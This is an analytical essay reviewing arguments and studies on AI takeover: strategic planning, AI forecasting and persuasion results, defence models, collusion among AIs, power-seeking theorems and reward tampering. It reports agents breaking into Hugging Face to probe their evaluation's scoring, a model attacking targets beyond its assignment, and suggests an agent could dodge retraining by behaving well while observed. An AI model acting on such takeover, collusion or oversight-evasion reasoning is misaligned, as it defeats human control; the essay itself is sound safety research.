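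Swedish men took cognitive tests when they entered the army. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of large companies about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1 per cent, or about three standard deviations above average.

This is fairly weak evidence about AI. Leaders can hire cleverer people to advise them, so their own scores needn't limit what their organisations can do. The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations for heads of the smallest firms to 0.85 for heads of the largest. And we can learn little from comparisons among people about a planner far outside the human range.

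Barak and Edelman have a better argument about training, which is that an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task learns nothing useful from attempts that reach a dead end. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 38,000 gets through 100 steps. Unlike AlphaZero, an agent in the real world can't go back and try another move.

A reader of their essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. This repeats Cohen's burden-of-proof argument, and it is weak for the same reason, since it gives no evidence that a winning strategy exists.

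A more serious problem is that an agent might not need to be a great strategist. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, marketing and parts of science. An agent with an ordinary long-term plan could still win if it were much better than its opponents at every short-term part of that plan. They can reply that the opponents would have the same short-term tools. Their conclusion therefore depends on people having tools as good as the agent's and using them in time.

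### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that we should worry about power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but their technology lets them alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think we can prevent it from turning that capability into dangerous amounts of power.

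Many of their methods already exist in other fields. An engineer can give a program access only to what it needs for its task, or install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a safety threshold. Auditors can check a system before anyone relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to let AI make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones.

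*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that intelligence can be used to gain power. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they employ very clever people, and an AI could hire people too. The reply also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI won't be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. If we treat a person and their AI as one unit, we credit the person with every improvement in the AI. Chess players once did well by working with an engine, but according to the reply, the human contribution became useless around 2013.

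Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, and their precautions would make a takeover harder. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, so restricting what agents are permitted to access isn't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is reasonable for an essay about economic change but leaves out the systems that could matter most in a takeover.

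### Can AI predict events better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that we can begin to check. They thought AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what is predictable. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI forecasting improved quickly in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus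 Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

The prediction allowed for AI to be about as good as people, so parity doesn't refute it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, warns that the tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict contests. It also notes that the agents still make mistakes that should be easy to fix, such as failing to read some web pages, which suggests that they haven't reached their limit.

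People disagree about how far AI could surpass human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for film takings. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, thinks there may be little predictable structure left for AI to find. The post argues in response that sport is a poor guide to everything else because leagues try to keep results uncertain. It puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent.

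There is some evidence that skill lets people predict further ahead. In a 2015 study, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This counts against the idea that intelligence stops helping beyond a short horizon, but a takeover plan might need to work over several years.

Planning also requires *conditional* forecasts, such as what will happen to the stock market if a particular party wins an election. A planner has to forecast what would happen if it took each of its possible actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, such as whether the party will win. Experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions.

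Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Streets with more police officers may have more crime, because the police go where they expect trouble. A planner that removed the officers to reduce crime would be confusing correlation with cause. Questions in forecasting tournaments also rarely involve opponents who are trying to deceive the forecaster, whereas defenders could deliberately give an agent false information.

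### Winning arguments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

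| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they studied what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

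The AI's main advantage was probably speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims generally changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The professional canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

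These results count against the view of Barak and Edelman, who doubted AI's powers of social manipulation and compared the task to persuading a dog to give up a bone. The results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people lose nothing by agreeing with a policy, and many give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this criticism in their essay, about an earlier study that also used small donations.

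The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. An agent could talk to people repeatedly, but nobody has tested whether that would make the effect last.

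### From an argument to an institution

Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But an institution's rules can matter more than the persuader's skill. Suppose five officials who all start out opposed vote on a proposal, and the AI has an independent 48 per cent chance of persuading each one. It would succeed about 46 per cent of the time if a majority is enough, but only about 2.5 per cent of the time if all five must agree.

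Officials deciding whether to hand over a power grid would also behave differently from survey participants. They could lose their jobs or go to prison for a bad decision. They could take a week to think, ask colleagues, and use another AI to check the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to high-stakes choices or to contests against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

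An agent might instead look for one employee who would give it access. If one person in a hundred would agree, approaching 300 people would give it about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But nearly all of the 300 would refuse, and any of them could report the request. The agent would do better if it could tell beforehand who would agree, or if its request looked harmless.

Influencing a decision also gives an agent much less power than controlling an institution. A government that takes an AI's advice on one matter can ignore it on the next. To stay in control, the agent would need people to keep following its instructions after seeing the results, or a way to punish them if they stopped.

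### When the game can be won

Assumption 6 covers only games that can be won, and it gives no reason to think that the agent starts in a winnable position. If, for example, there is a 30 per cent chance that it does, and the agent wins 95 per cent of winnable games, it takes over 28.5 per cent of the time. Cohen's 5 per cent doubt about Assumption 6 affects only the 95 per cent figure.

The defenders start with nearly all of the computers, factories, money and weapons. They also have many options, such as cutting off electricity, isolating a network, arresting the agent's human helpers or changing the law partway through the contest.

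But these resources help only if people use them. The defenders may not know that an AI is working against them, and they may disagree about which system is responsible. They might hesitate to turn off an AI that runs hospitals or banks, because doing so would cause immediate harm. The agent could also be helping a government in an existing conflict, and that government might refuse to give up its most useful system.

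### Who gains more from better search?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, because they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. Google, for example, has used language models to help find flaws in open-source software, though attackers can use similar tools.

A simple model shows when better search favours defence. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other. The defenders search first and fix everything they find. On average, the attackers then find 100 × q × (1 − q) flaws that the defenders missed.

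| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number left for attackers to use | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attackers benefit until each side finds half of them, and after that the defenders benefit. But if one flaw is enough for an attack, the attackers keep a good chance of success until the defenders find nearly all of the flaws.

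Real defenders could do better than this. If both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. Barak and Edelman hope that AI tools will make it practical to prove mathematically that important software is secure, which would remove whole classes of flaws. A network can also have several layers of protection, so one flaw may get an attacker only as far as the next layer.

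Real defenders can also do worse. If they find every flaw but fix only 80 of the 100 in time, attackers with good tools can still use the other 20. Some weaknesses have no quick fix. No software update makes people immune to persuasion, and doctors need months to test a vaccine on people, even if an AI designs it in a day. Attackers gain most from better search when they can act immediately but defenders have to wait.

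### When there are several advanced AIs

The defenders might have AI systems as capable as the agent. They would then no longer be obviously weaker, and we couldn't use Assumption 6 to predict who would win. But these systems would protect people only if they opposed the takeover.

AI systems with different goals have a reason to report each other's takeover plans, because a takeover by one would give it power over the others. Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of ten AI systems, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If the ten are copies of the same model, they may all make the same choice, and the chance of silence could be as high as 80 per cent, the same as for a single system.

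The agents in the Hugging Face breach cooperated, but systems from rival companies would have less in common. They would have to agree on how to divide what they gained and trust one another not to keep everything. Very capable systems might find ways to enforce such an agreement, perhaps by inspecting one another's code. They might also settle for a smaller share to avoid a contest that any of them could lose.

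Rivalry doesn't guarantee that people keep control either. The AI on the winning side could end up with the power, as in the war between human factions that Kokotajlo imagines. Rivalry helps people most when they can still replace the systems that protect them.

### A proof that superhuman AI is impossible

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) offers a proof that a superhuman AI cannot exist under certain conditions. The proof concerns games in which two players take turns and can see every previous move. Ismail defines a superhuman AI as one that does better than a representative human in at least one such game and never does worse than that human in any. Experts must also never judge its play to be below the human average.

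The theorem has three premises:

- **Access.** The human can read the AI's code at any point and treat its strategy as known.
- **Rationality.** The human chooses the best response to that strategy.
- **Freedom of the Mind.** The AI can't copy the human's brain or otherwise reliably predict the human's choices.

The proof uses the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total prize grows each turn, and whoever stops gets the larger share. For example, a player who stops on turn 1 might get £2 while the other gets nothing. The payments might be £10 and £8 on turn 9, and £11 and £9 on turn 10.

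Whoever has the last turn does best by stopping. The player before them can expect this, and so should stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so two players who follow it stop on the first turn and get almost nothing. In experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn more.

The AI now has two options, and both disqualify it as superhuman. If it nearly always stops at once, it earns less than most people do, so experts will judge its play to be below average. If it is reasonably likely to continue, the human can exploit this. For example, a human who knows that the AI will stop on turn 10 can stop on turn 9 and get £10 to the AI's £8. Ismail has the players swap roles and repeat the contest, so the human's advantage doesn't depend on who goes first.

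The theorem doesn't rule out an AI that could take over. An AI that lost at the centipede game but beat people at everything else wouldn't meet Ismail's definition, yet it could still be extremely dangerous. Takeover also differs from the centipede game, which has only two players, who see every move.

The Access premise limits the result even more. Ismail accepts that without it, the human may guess the AI's strategy wrongly, and superhuman AI becomes possible again. An agent planning a takeover would have good reason to hide its strategy. Even with a copy of its code, people might not be able to work out what it would do, because a modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers that are hard to interpret. They could run the copy in invented situations, as the researchers who beat KataGo did, but the agent might behave differently in a real one.

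Rationality is also demanding because it requires finding the best response, which is easy in the centipede game but could be extremely hard in a contest over the world's infrastructure. Ismail recommends making research on superhuman AI widely accessible so that people can study the systems they might face. This would help defenders look for weaknesses but could also help careless or hostile developers build such systems.

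## If a planner found such a plan, would it choose it?

A planner that has found a takeover plan still has to compare it with its other options. Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and carrying on with its ordinary work at 0.6. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth p on average, so an agent that maximises expected value will make the attempt only if p is above 0.6.

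More generally, if success is worth S, failure F and ordinary work W, the agent needs a chance of success above (W − F)/(S − F). With S fixed at 1, the threshold varies a lot:

| Situation | Ordinary work | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| The agent finds better ways to do its ordinary work | 0.95 | 0 | 95% |
| Failure costs the agent little | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20% |
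| People are about to replace the agent | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |

Having more available actions can therefore make the agent either more or less inclined to attempt a takeover. Extra actions never lower its best chance of takeover or the best value of its ordinary work. Suppose access to a company's bank account raises the chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 80 per cent. The agent now prefers to attempt a takeover if the access also raises the value of ordinary work from 0.6 to 0.7, but it prefers to keep doing its job if that value rises to 0.95.

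How much an agent can gain from ordinary work depends on its goal. An agent that only wants to book restaurant tables might already get nearly everything it wants that way, and controlling the world's power stations would hardly help. To predict that advanced agents would usually choose takeover, we need a reason to think it would help much more with most of their goals.

### A junction with three endings

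In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for such a reason in the structure of the agent's environment. In a simplified version of their example, an agent stands at a junction. Going left leads to a switch that turns it off permanently. Going right leads to a hallway with doors to a library and a garden, and the agent can stay in either forever.

A reward function gives each of these states a number. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s, roughly, as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

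POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

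If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state gives. The hallway has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers. A hallway with 99 doors would have a power of 0.99.

Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so its brief time in the hallway doesn't count. Any three rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. The agent goes left in the two cases where being off gets the 10, and right in the other four.

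The general proof uses a swap. If a reward function makes left the best choice, exchanging its rewards for being off and being in the library makes right the best choice. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they say that most reward functions favour an action.

The swap works because the right-hand branch contains a copy of the left-hand branch. If we relabel "off" as "library", everything the agent could end up doing on the left becomes something it could end up doing on the right. The theorem requires this symmetry and separate endings for the two branches. Many large environments meet both conditions. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost sees one final screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of endings. Most reward functions therefore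 favour escaping, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

A risky choice can break the symmetry. Suppose the right-hand path has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The agent can reach any ending on the left with certainty, but none on the right, so no relabelling can match them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy. A takeover attempt that might fail carries this kind of risk, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether an agent would make one.

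Seeking power can also be a detour. In another of their examples, one path leads to three possible endings, while a second leads more directly to two of the same three. The first path gives the agent more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But with random rewards, the direct path is best two-thirds of the time, because that is how often it leads to the agent's favourite ending. Similarly, an agent that can do its job without first taking over the world may find takeover a waste of time.

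The definition of power also counts options that an agent could never find. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with 10^(10^10) possible actions, where one path has two extra endings that the agent can reach only by picking exactly the right action. This path offers more power under the definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those endings, and can do more on a path with fewer endings that are easier to reach. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where a buyer doesn't have the power to win just because some choice of ticket would win.

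### Agents that choose imperfectly

Trained systems rarely make the best possible choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of perfect choice with the weaker assumption that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. The settings might be its reward function or anything else that affects its decisions.

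An agent at the junction is *retargetable* from left to right if some fixed rearrangement of its settings turns every setting that sends it left into one that sends it right. At least as many settings then send it right as left. If n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings send it right as left. Here n is 2, because being off can trade places with either the library or the garden. This matches the count of four to two.

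The result applies even to an agent that picks one of the three endings at random and goes there. This agent has no goal, yet two-thirds of the time it avoids the ending in which it is off. It still needs the skill to reach the ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to somebody who drives to a randomly chosen destination, rather than somebody who turns the steering wheel at random.

They argue that more capable training methods will usually be more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects treasure from rooms full of traps. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the treasure could send it to another one. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can reach much more of the game, so changing the rewards can change where it goes.

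This suggests that agents will tend more strongly to seek power as they become more capable. But an agent that developers can easily redirect towards power is also easy to redirect away from it. The outcome depends on how well developers choose the settings, which the theorem doesn't measure because it only counts settings.

### Staying alive is not taking over

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems prove much less than the argument for catastrophe requires. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. So even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone so far that people permanently lose control. The theorems are mainly about keeping options open and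 avoiding shutdown, and Pac-Man does both when he runs away from a ghost.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI. The theorems count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. If 99 per cent of reward functions favoured resisting shutdown, a developer who reliably chose from the remaining 1 per cent would avoid the problem. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorems don't show how hard it is.

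In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that small errors in an agent's goals wouldn't be enough to make it choose such a plan. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but no reason to overthrow a government. The agent would have to care far too little about the harm of people losing control, or so much about something else that it would accept that harm.

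The threshold example shows the same thing. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the agent's main goal, but the agent also counts the harm to people as a loss of 0.5. Success is then worth 0.5 overall. If ordinary work is worth 0.6, the agent won't attempt a takeover even if success is certain.

Thorstad thinks that systems trained on huge amounts of human writing are likely to understand such harms. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Then he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

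This is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of how an agent would behave during a long task when nobody is asking it about ethics. In AISI's simulation, for example, GPT-6 Astra often attacked targets outside its assignment. Those attacks show why we can't rely only on a model's good answers to ethical questions, though they were far less serious than a decision to disempower humanity.

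Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, in discussing how strongly an AI might want power, that a country can seek power without destroying all its rivals, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. This is more reassuring about extinction than about takeover, since a country that cared about its neighbours might still conquer them.

### How strong is the tendency?

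In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what rational agents would do if we chose their desires at random. He finds that they would tend to leave less to chance, protect their present desires from change, and keep more choices open. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves, and concludes that the tendencies he does find only weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

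A weak preference between individual plans can still add up to a strong tendency. Suppose an agent has 100 complete plans, 90 of which begin with gaining more control over the future. If each plan is equally likely to be best for a random set of desires, there is a 90 per cent chance that the best plan begins with gaining control.

Whether real choices look like this depends on how many plans benefit from early control. In an online discussion of Gallow's work, a reader argued that most random agents would gain power early and use it later, because control over the future is so valuable. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what such agents would do. He also distinguishes between agents that choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it, and agents that choose again at each step. An agent of the second type might gain power to keep its options open, then use it in a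 way its original plan didn't include.

### Why near-absolute power is different

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first.

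But most real choices involve giving something up. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With a *veto*, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. With a *boost*, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The average value of each to an agent depends on what it wants:

| Agent's goals | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
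|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto, because it only has to avoid one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the boost. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose, so we also need to know something about the agent's goals.

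This problem disappears if the agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes everything the veto and the boost offer, so any agent that maximises expected value would find it at least as good as either. It is probably impossible in practice, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

He allows for exceptions when the agent already expects to get most of what it wants, or when seeking power would have serious downsides for it. In a world where many powerful people and AI systems limit one another, an agent might have little chance of dominating the rest and a lot to lose by trying. We could then predict little about what it would do from its general interest in power. An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, whatever the results.

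Tarsney's point implies that whether a good takeover plan exists affects whether an agent would want to attempt a takeover, as well as whether it could succeed. Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0, while the value it places on ordinary work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on its goals. The share of agents that would attempt a takeover then equals the chance of success. If the best plan has a 2 per cent chance of working, 2 per cent of agents would try it, and about 1 in 2,500 would both try and succeed. If the best plan has a 95 per cent chance, about 90 per cent would both try and succeed.

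The assumption about how goals are distributed is arbitrary, and Tarsney considers finding a well-motivated one an open problem. But the connection doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The easier someone thinks takeover would be, the more attempts they should expect, as well as more successes.

An agent would choose based on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. The optimiser's curse could lead it to overrate a hopeless plan and attempt it. It might also pass over a plan that would have worked. An attempt that was bound to fail could still do a lot of damage, though it might also warn people about the danger.

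### Securing the source of reward

Cohen and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect an agent to seek power, which doesn't depend on goals being chosen at random. An agent that settles on the reward signal as its goal, as in the magic-box example, has an incentive to take control of that signal. Researchers sometimes call this *wireheading*.

How much the agent would gain from a takeover depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose an agent gets full reward for doing its job, but at the end of each year there is a 1 per cent chance that people replace it and its reward stops. It can expect about 96 per cent of the maximum reward over ten years, but only about 10 per cent over a thousand. If a successful takeover would guarantee the full reward and a failed one would bring nothing, an agent planning ten years ahead would gain from trying only if its chance of success were above about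 96 per cent. For an agent planning a thousand years ahead, that threshold falls to about 10 per cent.

This explains why BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, cares only about rewards within the current episode. There may be other ways to remove the motive. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, examines when an agent has a reason to interfere with its rewards and describes design principles for preventing it. For example, an agent could judge every future outcome by its present reward function, so that it would gain nothing by rewriting the function. The agent might still falsify the information that goes into the function, for instance by putting a piece of paper in front of a camera, and preventing that requires a different solution.

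### Does training make an agent want reward?

The most important objection to this account is that a system trained with rewards may not be trying to get them. Turner and Tadepalli mention this argument, which Turner had made earlier in 2022. During training, rewards determine how a program adjusts the system's neural network, so they strengthen whatever behaviour came before them. Training could therefore produce a system that likes solving problems or helping people and has no particular interest in the rewards themselves.

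Such a system might understand that it could tamper with its reward and still not want to. A person can likewise know that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse it because they expect it to change what they care about. So an agent could be excellent at working out where its reward comes from, as Assumption 1 requires, without wanting to control the source.

Cohen replies that an agent can't be good at getting rewards in general unless it is trying to get them. He imagines an agent that plays many unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to test ideas about what produces reward in each game, then act on the best one. Cohen argues that once the agent learned that this strategy works, it would use it elsewhere. He thinks people are a poor counterexample because evolution gave us many goals directly, while an agent trained only by reward has no other source of goals.

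The video games are a convincing reason to expect some agents to pay close attention to reward, but a less convincing reason to expect takeover. A student can be very good at working out what each teacher wants without being tempted to break into the school and change the grades. The agent's training might never have rewarded it for interfering with the scoring system, or might have punished every attempt that people noticed. The video games don't establish how the agent would generalise to an opportunity unlike any in its training.

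Cohen accepts that some agents would probably learn the intended goal. An agent that had only seen chess positions would probably take its goal to be winning at chess, because a world with only a chessboard in it is much simpler to describe than a planet with a computer that simulates a chessboard. He expects agents that work in the real world to learn the intended goal less often, since they need to understand computers and people anyway.

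Some evidence suggests that trained systems try to learn how people score them. METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand the evaluation's scoring program. This looks like an early step in Cohen's account, because the agents investigated the source of their scores, which went well beyond their assignment. But they were working on a single evaluation, and METR's finding doesn't show that they aimed to control their scores permanently or would have fought people to do so.

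Even an agent that didn't care about reward might want to control the system that delivers it. Developers use rewards to change what an agent does, and Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to protect those desires from change. So the agent might resist retraining to protect whatever it does care about. But it might also be able to avoid retraining by behaving well while people were watching, which would usually be much less risky than trying to take over the world.
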